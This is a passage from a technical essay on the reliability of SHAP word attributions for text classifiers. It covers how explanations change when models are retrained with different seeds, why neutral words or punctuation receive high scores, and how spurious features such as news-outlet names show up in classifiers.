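For a transformer, the report should state what replaces hidden words, whether hidden words keep their positions, and what the model outputs for a fully masked text. Instead of drawing a new background sample, researchers can repeat the calculation with a second way of hiding words, such as using the attention mask instead of the mask token. If "time" scores positive with one method and negative with the other, its sign depends on how the explainer hides words, and the score alone is not evidence that the model treats "time" as positive or negative.

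## Does the explanation survive retraining the model?

Developers often retrain text classifiers, for example to add new data. Even with the same data and settings, retraining usually produces a slightly different model because training involves chance. For most transformer classifiers, developers start with a model already trained on general text, add a classification head (a small set of new layers that produces the class scores), and fine-tune the model for the task. The random seed typically controls the head's starting weights, the order of the training texts, and which neurons dropout switches off.

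Exact SHAP values depend on the model only through its outputs. So if the values change after retraining, and reruns have ruled out calculation error, the model's outputs have changed, at least for partial texts.

### Why equally accurate models rely on different words

Texts often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Suppose "edge" and "seat" occur in the training reviews only in the phrase "on the edge of my seat", and the data require their weights in a word-count model to total 3 log-odds. Any two weights with that total fit equally well. Each review with the phrase changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them at the start of training never disappears:

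| | "edge", start | "seat", start | "edge", end | "seat", end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Second seed | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If a word counts as 1 when present and the background is an empty text, the final weights are also the SHAP values. The top word is "edge" in the first model and "seat" in the second, although both models give the whole phrase +3. Their scores differ when a review contains only one of the words. In "I left my seat early", "seat" gets +0.9 from the first model and +2.1 from the second. The developer can infer from this disagreement that the two words always appeared together in the training data and may appear separately in new reviews.

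Penalizing large weights in a logistic regression removes this freedom. If two weights must total 3, the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 1.5, so every run ends there. Neural networks generally have no such unique solution.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method can produce a faithful, stable and complete ranking of words when equally good models rely on different words. If one model relies more on "edge" and another more on "seat", a faithful ranking must put a different word first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking cannot declare a tie. Their survey found unstable importance rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. These rankings average a feature's importance over many cases, so the figure does not apply directly to the words of a single sentence.

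SHAP values depend on the type of model as well as the random seed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that predicted the same classes on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed strongly, but tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones, partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions between features and has to spread their effect over individual features. Such disagreement is informative, since a transformer that scores "good" differently from a word-count model may be using the words around it. However, two models can predict the same class with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, so some of the disagreement may only reflect this difference in output.

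Models that differ only in their seed can also behave differently even when their accuracy is similar. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports that the balanced accuracy of one large transformer for detecting toxic text stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while a measure of its fairness towards religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. These figures don't involve an explanation method, so the variation comes from the models themselves.

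### Two initialisations and a random head

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how far SHAP values for transformers depend on the starting weights. They used four datasets: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and short biographies labelled by profession. For the encoder, the pretrained part of each classifier, they used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. For each of the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the head. The two predicted the same class for 88 to 98 per cent of test texts.

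They also replaced the head of the first classifier with an untrained one with random weights. If attributions reflect what a classifier has learned, the two trained models should agree with each other much more than the trained model agrees with the random-head one. Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens by the Jaccard index, using only texts for which both models predicted the same class:

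| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random head | Cases where the two figures differ by 10 points or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |

The last three methods all use gradients. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a neutral input to the real text, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input.

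For lists of equal length, the Jaccard index of 65 per cent for retrained models means that two lists share about 79 per cent of their tokens. The index of 29 per cent for random heads means that they share about 45 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for two random choices. The overlap is therefore clearly higher for retrained models than for random heads, even though about a fifth of the top tokens change when the head starts from different weights. RoBERTa on IMDB is an exception, with an index of 85 per cent for the random head and only 50 per cent for the retrained model. That random head predicted the same class almost regardless of which tokens were hidden. Without this case, the average index for random heads falls from 29 to 25 per cent.

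The gradient methods give nearly the same results in both comparisons, probably because the random-head model keeps the trained model's encoder. Zafar and colleagues also scored tokens by the size of the gradient, not its direction. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the plain gradient put the same eight tokens in the top quarter for both models, including the comma and the full stop. A high rank for punctuation is therefore poor evidence that the classifier learned to use it.

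The two trained models also shared most of their encoder, because training changed at most its last two layers. Fine-tuning the whole encoder could produce larger differences, so the 65 per cent for SHAP may be optimistic for classifiers trained that way.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods fail the test, since models that make the same predictions should have the same attributions. This conclusion is too strong for SHAP, because models that agree on complete texts may still differ on the partial texts SHAP uses to compute attributions.

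They also found that explanations of the random-head models identified influential tokens better than chance. For BERT on SST-2, hiding 26 per cent of the tokens in SHAP order was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 49 per cent in random order. A classifier with a random head still computes its output from the text, so a faithful explanation should find the tokens that affect that output. The result, which they count as another failure, is therefore better read as a warning that a good faithfulness score is no evidence that the model has learned its task.

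### Scoring whole sentences

When two words in the same sentence swap importance, their combined score may stay the same. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, therefore tested whether explanations are more stable for sentences than for tokens. They hid and revealed whole sentences in film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, with the same four types of encoder. The table gives the median change in the Jaccard index from using sentences instead of tokens, as a range over the encoders:

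| Texts | Two trained models | Trained model and random head | Reruns on one trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +5 to +22 points | −17 to +14 | +62 to +67 |
| Medical abstracts | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 | +25 to +65 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | +12 to +36 |

Sentence scores were more stable than token scores between trained models for reviews and abstracts, but less stable for Wikipedia articles. With BERT, 53 per cent of film reviews had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in both models, but none had exactly the same top tokens.

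The lists of sentences are very short, so two lists can easily have nothing in common by chance. An average film review has ten sentences, so its top quarter is two or three. Two random choices of two sentences out of ten have no overlap 62 per cent of the time. The study found no overlap between the trained and random-head models in 49 per cent of reviews, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between them than it seems.

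Sentence scores agree better between reruns than token scores mostly because they are easier to calculate. For a review of ten sentences, the study's budget of just over 2,000 model runs is enough to test every combination of sentences. When Zafar and colleagues instead calculated token scores and added them up within each sentence, the improvement between reruns disappeared for film reviews. With three of the four encoders, however, the overlap between the two trained models was still 10 to 17 points higher than for tokens. Adding up scores within a sentence therefore seems to reduce the effect of retraining, even if it does not reduce calculation error.

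The rerun results also make the token figures harder to interpret. A median gain of 62 points for BERT on film reviews means that, for at least half of the reviews, two runs on the same model had a Jaccard index of at most 38 per cent for tokens. Yet the earlier study reported an average of 68 per cent between two different BERT models on the same dataset. Its figure may be higher because it used the same random partial texts for both models, so that their sampling errors partly matched. If so, a user who draws new partial texts for each model should expect less agreement.

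Sentence scores are also less precise. When text was removed in SHAP order, BERT's classification of film reviews changed after 15 per cent of the text was hidden token by token, compared with 61 per cent sentence by sentence. The benefit for readers is uncertain too. Paid online workers labelled 84 per cent of film reviews correctly with highlighted sentences, 80 per cent with highlighted tokens and 87 per cent with no highlighting. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 65, 61 and 62 per cent, in the same order. The difference between sentences and tokens was not statistically significant on either dataset after correction for multiple comparisons.

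### Stability depends on the task and the class

Explanations can differ much more when training updates the whole encoder. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. LRP has no random steps, so rerunning it on the same model gives the same result.

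The accuracies of the 100 best models ranged from 95.4 to 96.6 per cent, not a statistically significant difference. For two short news texts, the explanations from these models had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.42. In one example, models from three seeds all classified the text correctly, but two emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third emphasised nouns such as "gouvernement". A developer who saw only one of the first two explanations might suspect a spurious feature, while one who saw only the third would probably be satisfied.

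A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the shares of verbs and adjectives, gave the same explanation every time. However, its accuracy was about seven points lower, at 88.9 per cent.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, a 2026 study by Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, examines what makes such explanations more or less stable. It also uses LRP, with 200 fine-tuned models per dataset, from which it selects models of similar accuracy. Its stability score is the average correlation between each model's word scores and the mean scores of the other models:

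$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}(e_i,\bar e_{-i})$$

Here m is the number of models, eᵢ is the list of word scores from model i, and ē₋ᵢ is the average list from the other models. When there are many models and their lists have similar spread, stability is roughly the square root of the average correlation between two models' lists. A stability of 0.7 therefore means that two models' lists have an average correlation of only about 0.5.

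The simplest dataset had two classes of ten-word sentences that differed only in the name "John" or "James". Stability was close to 1, and nearly all the relevance was on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered stability slightly, although all models were still 100 per cent accurate.

The next dataset replaced "James" with a random word, so the absence of "John" defined the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, because no word in the text marks it. The words with the highest average relevance were at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

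SHAP with masking has a similar problem. If a classifier checks only for "John", its output is the same for every masked version of a text without that name. All exact SHAP values are then zero, and the base value equals the prediction. In a real model, tiny effects of other words would determine the ranking, so it helps to check the total size of the scores before comparing their order.

The study also compared two realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics from mathematics abstracts, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, than for models that separated news from opinion articles, with about 96 per cent. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but they acknowledge that text length and language could also contribute. The abstracts are in English and average 148 tokens, while the articles are in French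 and average 339. The tasks also used different pretrained models, RoBERTa and CamemBERT. Given these differences, the comparison cannot establish that more accurate models have more stable explanations.

These text experiments vary all the sources of randomness in training at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated them in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, training 100 neural networks for each source. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap of top features more than changing the order of training examples or the random dropout. On images, the effects of the sources differed less. In a fine-tuned transformer, only the head starts from random weights, so order and dropout may matter relatively more for text.

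### Finding words that survive 100 retrainings

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, used repeated training to find the words that characterise a whole class. They used Integrated Gradients, not SHAP, to explain XLM-R, a multilingual transformer that sorted 38,760 web texts into eight kinds of writing, such as opinion, how-to and song lyrics. Their procedure also works with SHAP values:

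1. Split the texts at random, with about two thirds for training and one third for validation. Give the pretrained model a new random head and fine-tune it.
2. Explain the validation texts that the model classifies correctly with a score above 0.7.
3. Scale the token scores so that their squares sum to one in each text. Give each word the highest score among its pieces, and select the 20 highest-scored words.
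4. Average each word's scores over the texts of a class.
5. Repeat all of this 100 times and keep the words selected in more than 70 per cent of the rounds.

The final filter changed the results greatly. For the class "informational description", the ten highest-scored words before filtering included "lollies", "verdant" and "exaggerating". The ten words scored between 0.79 and 0.93, but nine were selected in only one round and the other in three. "Abstract" ranked 45th with a score of 0.56, but it was selected in 98 rounds. To collect 100 stable words per class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

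Rare words dominate the unfiltered list because a high score in one text is enough for a high average. The filter removes them, but it does not distinguish rare words from unstable ones. A word in only one text appears in the validation set in about 33 of 100 rounds, so it cannot reach 70 per cent even if its score is the same in every model. A word in five texts appears in the validation set in about 87 rounds.

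No word passed the filter for "spoken", the class the model predicted worst. Its F1 score, which combines the share of spoken texts found with the share of "spoken" predictions that were right, averaged 26 per cent and varied greatly between rounds. Only correct predictions contribute words, so a round in which the model recognised few spoken texts could select few words for that class. The procedure may therefore partly explain the lack of stable words.

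Rönnqvist and colleagues compared XLM-R with a word-count model, a linear support vector machine. Among the top 100 filtered words, the average selection frequency was 92 per cent for the word-count model and 74 per cent for XLM-R. The comparison favours the word-count model because it could select 1,000 words per class in each round, while XLM-R could select only 20 per text. The word-count model's overall F1 score was slightly lower, at 65 per cent compared with 68 for XLM-R.

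Words that remain stable across retraining are not always plausible. "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" were each selected for "opinion" in 97 or 98 rounds. In the French articles that Bogaert and colleagues used, the names of the same four days were among the highest-scored words for news. The class associated with weekdays evidently depends on the collection of texts, and retraining on the same collection reproduces the association.

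Explanations can also follow reproducible patterns even when individual ones change between seeds. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared the highest-scored token across seeds for BERT and its successor ModernBERT. Even where the seeds disagreed, the distribution of top tokens had regularities that random noise could not explain.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute SHAP values from at least 25 models. If Δ is the gap between two features' average importance and σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between them, their formula for the number of models is

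$$M=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The factor 2.71 is 1.645 squared, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of the wrong order if the errors are normally distributed. A gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 requires 25 models. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and the right result is a tie, such as 1.5 each for "edge" and "seat".

Many studies can retrain a model only a few times. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which uses SHAP to look for words that make test questions function differently for different groups, retrained each of its two models once with a new seed. A single retraining can reveal instability but gives a poor estimate of how much there is. If a word is in the top five for half of all possible models, two models will still agree half the time on whether it belongs there.

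An average can also hide differences between models, so Apicella and colleagues advise reporting the standard deviation across models or how often each feature is among the top k. For texts, adding up the scores of words that usually occur together also helps. If the total for "edge" and "seat" is stable while their individual scores vary, the phrase contributes consistently across models, and only the split between the two words changes.

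The average SHAP values across retrained models describe what a training procedure tends to produce, and they may not match any single model. To explain why the classifier in use rejected a particular message, a developer needs that classifier's own SHAP values. The developer needs retrained copies to support a broader claim, such as that classifiers trained on these reviews rely on "time".

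## Why would a neutral word such as "time" or "period" be scored as sentiment-bearing?

A neutral word can get a large SHAP value for at least six reasons, not all of them faults of the classifier. The calculation may be inaccurate, the word may share the credit for a phrase, or hiding the word may make the text read unnaturally. The classifier may also have linked the word to a label during training. That link can be a real regularity, a coincidence in a small training set, or a shortcut created by the data collection method.

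| Cause | Example | Sign that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or background error | "I saw it for the third time." | The score of "time" shrinks or changes sign with more samples or a new background |
| Credit shared within a phrase | "A complete waste of time." | Hiding "waste" removes the effect of "time" |
| Unnatural masked text | "It's also, clearly, great fun." | The score of the second comma depends heavily on what replaces it |
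| Real but unobvious regularity | "It broke just after the warranty period." | "Period" predicts the same label in new reviews, and its usual phrases explain why |
| Chance association | "Her sister made the period costumes." | The link disappears in new texts from the same source |
| Shortcut from data collection | "Viewing period: 3–9 March." | The link holds on the websites used for training but disappears on others |

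The last example assumes that only one website prints a viewing period above its reviews, and that its reviewers dislike most films. Several causes can affect the same word's score. It makes sense to start with checks that need only extra model runs, because testing a learned link requires new labelled texts.

"Period" also has several meanings. In "the worst film of the year, period" it adds emphasis, so a negative score is plausible. In American English it is the name of the full stop, but a transformer's tokenizer gives the word and the punctuation mark separate tokens, and their scores are unrelated.

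### Scores that depend on the method or on neighbouring words

If "time" scores +0.4 in one run and −0.1 in a run with more samples, the first score was probably noise. Scores also depend on the attribution method. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes a method that gave "the" and "in" less credit than other methods did for the same question classifier. The paper presents this as an advantage because it fits the way people read, but that is evidence only of plausibility, since a classifier may well use function words to recognise a type of question.

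A shared phrase is easy to recognise when neighbouring words have similar scores. In the earlier example of a model that subtracts 3 from the log-odds only if "waste", "of" and "time" are all present, each of the three words gets −1. Four model runs can test whether "time" depends on "waste":

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{\text{time}\})-v(N\setminus\{\text{waste}\})+v(N\setminus\{\text{waste},\text{time}\})$$

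The result is zero if "time" has the same effect with and without "waste". For this model the result is −3, so "time" matters only as part of the phrase. In "a good time for everyone", the same model gives "time" a score of zero.

A word-count model with only single-word features can't represent the phrase "waste of time". If the phrase is common in negative training reviews, "time" may get a negative weight of its own, which also lowers the score of "a good time". The same odd score for "time" in "a waste of time" is therefore harmless in the transformer, but in the word-count model it comes from a weight that leads to errors elsewhere.

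Highlighting whole phrases can prevent some of the confusion. In *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018), no word was ever highlighted on its own for a small neural network trained on Amazon reviews, although the network's filters processed words in pairs, which encourages this pattern. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six explanation methods, including the partition explainer, on DistilBERT. The methods often chose different words from the same grammatical phrase, and agreed more when compared by phrase instead of by token.

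Masking can make a text unnatural, which can give even a comma a score. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier's probability for the positive class is 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers it to 0.890, a fall of 1.75 in log-odds, which would be a large score for many sentiment words. Replacing the comma with "a" instead gives a probability of 0.977, so the padding token probably caused most of the fall.

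Kim and colleagues replace each token with every likely alternative that BERT suggests and average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Across 500 explanations of film-review sentences, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 when tokens were replaced with padding. Both methods change one token at a time. SHAP hides many at once, so the problem may be worse there.

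But a low score with plausible replacements doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the word. If BERT is almost certain that a comma belongs in the gap, the average hardly differs from the original output, even if the classifier relies on the comma. *Double Trouble* (2021), which questions the method, includes the phrase "a good stepping stone". BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of about 0.98, so the method would give the word a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it.

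Larger models have the same problem. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested Google's language model Gemma as a classifier. Texts often fell outside the range of its normal inputs when tokens were erased, replaced with mask or unknown-word tokens, or hidden by the attention mask. The earlier advice to compare two ways of hiding words therefore applies to larger models too. If masks push every prediction towards one class, as Sridhar and colleagues describe, most neutral words will have small scores with the same sign.

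### What transformers do with a full stop

A high score for a full stop may also reflect how the model processes sentences. Many language models process text from left to right, so the vector for each token can contain information only about that token and the ones before it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the full stop is a natural place to store information about a whole sentence, because it is the first position where all of it is available.

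Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found such storage for sentiment. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of left-to-right models, they located a direction in the internal vectors that corresponds to positive or negative sentiment. They then tested Pythia on film-review sentences that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it from the commas alone reduced accuracy to 82 per cent, nearly half as large a drop.

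Another test used texts about people who love or hate parties, and the model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. Replacing the model's internal values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those in the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15, so full stops may matter more in long texts.

Models differ in how much they rely on such storage. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer simple logic questions, then set internal values to zero, layer by layer, to find where the full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good answers. They found five such layers among GPT-2's twelve, one among the 24 of a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma.

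These experiments change a model's internal values, while SHAP changes the input text. If SHAP hides a comma, the model processes the whole text again and may store the information at another token. In one experiment, Tigges and colleagues had to freeze the model's attention to stop it from bypassing the altered commas. A comma that is important to the model's internal computation can therefore have a small SHAP value.

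Deleting punctuation from the input is closer to what SHAP does. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted it for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on exam questions and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on a test of finding facts in long texts. When they asked GPT-4o to delete only function words and punctuation marks unnecessary to the meaning, accuracy on the exam questions still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Some of these losses may occur because deletion makes the text unnatural.

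BERT has less need to store information at full stops, because each token's vector can draw on the entire text and a special token at the start is available for classification. The evidence on whether it still does so is mixed. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that attention heads in BERT's deeper layers, which combine information from different tokens using a set of weights, often concentrate on full stops and commas. However, a token's contribution depends on both its weight and the size of the vector being weighted. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that these vectors were small for punctuation, so punctuation generally contributed little.

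*Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) reports that BERT's vectors for full stops and commas vary a lot with the surrounding words, even between sentences with the same meaning, so they contain some information about the context. But *Let's Eat Grandma* (2021) reports that BERT can give nearly the same overall vector to two sentences that differ in punctuation, which suggests that removing a punctuation mark often has little effect on the output.

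The explanation method can also give punctuation high scores. Kamp and colleagues applied several methods to a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Punctuation made up about 10 per cent of the four highest-scored tokens with three gradient-based methods, but not with LIME or the partition explainer. The model was the same each time, and the full stops could hardly have indicated the label because nearly every example contained two.

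SHAP also has such preferences. *Explanation Bias is a Product* found the same regular patterns among top tokens with SHAP's partition explainer, even in models trained on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels. A consistently high score for a full stop is therefore not enough to show that the model learned a useful rule about it.

The sign of a full stop's score across many sentences helps explain why it is scored as sentiment-bearing. If the model stores a sentence's sentiment at the full stop, the score should tend to be positive after praise and negative after complaints. If the model uses the full stop as a shortcut, the score should favour the same class after both. A full stop may also support whichever class the model predicts because the text looks abnormal without it, so it is worth trying another replacement before concluding that it stores sentiment.

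Removing all punctuation cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) describes a detector of machine-written text that became less accurate without punctuation. The paper explains the drop as an effect of disrupted sentence structure, because many other tokens also had high attributions. This may be right, but a detector can rely on those tokens and also use punctuation as a cue.

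A punctuation cue that helps on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Nightmare at test time* (2018), removing punctuation from newspaper sentences increased the errors of one parser (a program that analyses grammar) by 67 per cent. On informal web texts with unusual punctuation, a parser trained without punctuation did better than the others.

### Odd words that really do predict the label

Some words that look wrong in an explanation are good evidence of sentiment. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied such words in Amazon reviews in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features for each of five product categories, using 200,000 reviews per category, half with one star and half with five. Every model had an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 test reviews per category. They used the models' weights rather than SHAP values,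 but in a linear model, the SHAP value of a word in the text usually has the same sign as its weight.

"Problems" was evidence for a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" was evidence for a negative review of a car product because customers expect a part to fit and seldom mention it when it does, but complain when it doesn't. "Money" was negative in phrases such as "waste of money" and "want my money back", even though other customers write "worth the money".

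For their user study, Qu and colleagues kept only words whose removal significantly reduced a model's performance, so these words were useful to the model. The large training sets also make it unlikely that the words' links to sentiment were coincidental, but the links can still be specific to one kind of product. "Minutes" was positive for car products, which customers install "in minutes", but negative for pet supplies, which "broke within minutes". A classifier trained on reviews of car products would therefore give "minutes" the wrong weight in reviews of pet supplies.

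The study had 300 participants, recruited online, who each judged four unintuitive words. They chose the sentiment that a word predicts, gave examples of its use, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no help. The others saw a pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing the word, 50 example reviews, a list of common phrases with the word, or the chart combined with either the reviews or the phrases. Compared with no help, the aids led to these statistically significant improvements:

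| Aid | Chose the right sentiment | Also accepted the word as evidence | Gave valid examples of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviews and chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without help, participants chose the right sentiment half the time, as if they were guessing. The chart's success in the first two columns is weak evidence of understanding, because the right answer was the classifier's answer and the chart nearly revealed it. Valid examples are a better measure, and the chart alone did not improve that result. Participants rated the chart alone no more understandable or trustworthy than no help, while both combinations improved these ratings. None of the aids made participants more confident.

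A developer puzzled by the score for "period" would probably benefit most from a list of the phrases in which the word occurs, with the number of positive and negative texts for each. If most of the negative reviews mention a "warranty period", the score makes sense. If the phrases have nothing in common, the score is more likely due to chance or a shortcut.

### Chance in a small training set

Qu and colleagues set aside words that are predictive only because of overfitting, which means that the model has learned peculiarities of its training data. Such words are common in small datasets. Suppose half of the training reviews are positive and a neutral word occurs in five of them. The probability that all five have the same label is

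$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac1{16}\approx 6\%$$

With 1,000 such words in the vocabulary, about 60 will occur in only one class by chance. The problem is smaller for words that occur in more reviews, but about 4 per cent of neutral words that occur in 20 reviews will still have at least 15 of those reviews in one class.

A logistic regression can give neutral words large weights, especially without a strong penalty on such weights. "Period" might score as positive just because the five training reviews that mention period costumes happened to be favourable, so the first thing to check is how often the word appears in the training data.

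The next check is to count labels in new texts. If "period" occurred in five of 2,000 training reviews, it should occur in about 25 of 10,000 new ones. Those 25 should be split roughly evenly between the classes if the original association was due to chance, but most should fall in the same class as before if it was real. Another option is to train a new model on a different sample of reviews. Retraining on the same sample is not enough, because any coincidence would still be in the data.

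### Two kinds of spurious word

Testing on new texts from the same source can rule out a chance link between a word and a label, but it cannot show whether the word is relevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of link between a word and a label. In one, a confounder is a common cause of both. For example, the title "Titanic" may occur mostly in positive reviews because a search engine returned favourable reviews of famous films. The confounder here is the way the reviews were selected. Replacing "Titanic" with another title would not change the reviewer's opinion.

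"Not" is different, because it does influence the opinion that a sentence expresses. It just doesn't settle it, since "not good" is negative and "not bad" is fairly positive. Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities, which they take from research on causality. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with word x and label y would lose that label if another fitting word replaced x. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither the word nor the label would get the label if someone added x:

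$$\mathrm{PN}=P\bigl(Y(X\neq x)\neq y\mid X=x,\,Y=y\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\bigl(Y(X=x)=y\mid X\neq x,\,Y\neq y\bigr)$$

Here Y(·) is the correct label after the change, not the model's prediction. "Titanic" and "not" both have a low PS, but only "not" has a high PN. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its PS is below 1, and admit that this may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any word. The distinction by PN is more useful, because a good classifier should ignore "Titanic" but has to react to "not".

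The definitions also distinguish between neutral-looking words that might have equally large SHAP values. In "a waste of time", replacing "time" with "money" or "talent" would leave the review negative, so "time" has a low PN. In "installs in minutes", replacing "minutes" with "hours" could turn praise into a complaint, so "minutes" has a fairly high PN. SHAP values don't capture this difference because they measure a word's effect on the model, not whether the correct label would change if the word were replaced. Finding that out requires a counterfactual edit and a person to judge the result.

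Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction with RoBERTa on pairs of sentences. As an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to some of the texts. When the labels were balanced, a model trained only on texts with "!!" did about as well on texts without it. The relevant feature was the number of words the two sentences share. Models trained on pairs with many shared words did poorly on pairs with few, even though the labels were again balanced. A difference in performance between texts with and without a feature therefore does not always indicate a shortcut.

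A 2021 paper by Gardner and colleagues treats any correlation between an individual word and the label as spurious. By that standard, even "not" on its own should give a model no information about the label. This is a reasonable warning against relying on one word, but it does not distinguish a film title from a word that changes the meaning of the sentence.

### A classifier that learned its news sources

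*Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) gives a real example of a confounder. It uses NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million news articles from 260 sources. Fact-checking organisations rated the sources, and each article got its source's label. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the outlet, without learning anything about unreliable news in general.

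Researchers trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features of 13,000 articles and a DistilBERT model on 10,000. In one experiment, they split the articles at random into training and test sets, and in the other they kept all articles from the same source in the same set.

| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% |

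DistilBERT's 7.5-point advantage almost disappeared on unseen sources. Bašić and colleagues conclude that both models had partly learned the style of individual outlets. New sources may also cover different subjects, so the fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove this. The logistic regression's weights are more direct evidence. The name of the Russian news agency TASS ranked third among 30,000 features, and "natural news", "breitbart" and "cnn" were also in the top 50. The top two were "apos", probably left over from the web code for an apostrophe, and "read more", a common link on news pages. These can identify a website, though a reader wouldn't see them as evidence of misinformation.

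Bašić and colleagues also examined several dozen SHAP explanations of DistilBERT's predictions. Function words were often prominent, and in one article ten of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. Their impression, which they did not check with a count, was that punctuation was much more common among the top features of misclassified articles. They think this may indicate that the model was uncertain. These articles may also have contained few words with strong effects, so that even small scores put punctuation in the top 20.

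For the logistic regression, Bašić and colleagues averaged absolute SHAP values over the dataset and compared the ranking with the model's weights. Eight features that name outlets were in the top 50 by weight but not by SHAP. Of the 32 features in the top 50 by SHAP but not by weight, 20 consisted of function words. One was "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. The researchers conclude that SHAP failed to find the source bias and may be unsuitable for text.

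That conclusion is too strong, because the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model, a word's average absolute SHAP value is its weight multiplied by how much its TF-IDF value typically varies:

$$\overline{|\phi_i|}=|\beta_i|\;\overline{|x_i-\bar x_i|}$$

Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.3 and its TF-IDF value typically differs from its average by 0.05. Its average absolute SHAP value is then 0.015. An outlet's name has a weight of 6 and a TF-IDF value of 0.2 in the one article in 200 where it appears, so its average absolute SHAP value is 0.012. "The" ranks higher even if every SHAP value is exact.

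With a linear model, the same common word can be the strongest evidence for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another, although they also consider this impossible. The word's SHAP value changes sign when the word is rarer in the article than in the background.

The outlet's name scores about 1.2 in log-odds in the one article that contains it, which probably puts it near the top of that article's explanation. Averaging each word's scores only over the texts that contain it would make such names much easier to find.

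## Do implausible attributions show that the model is weak?

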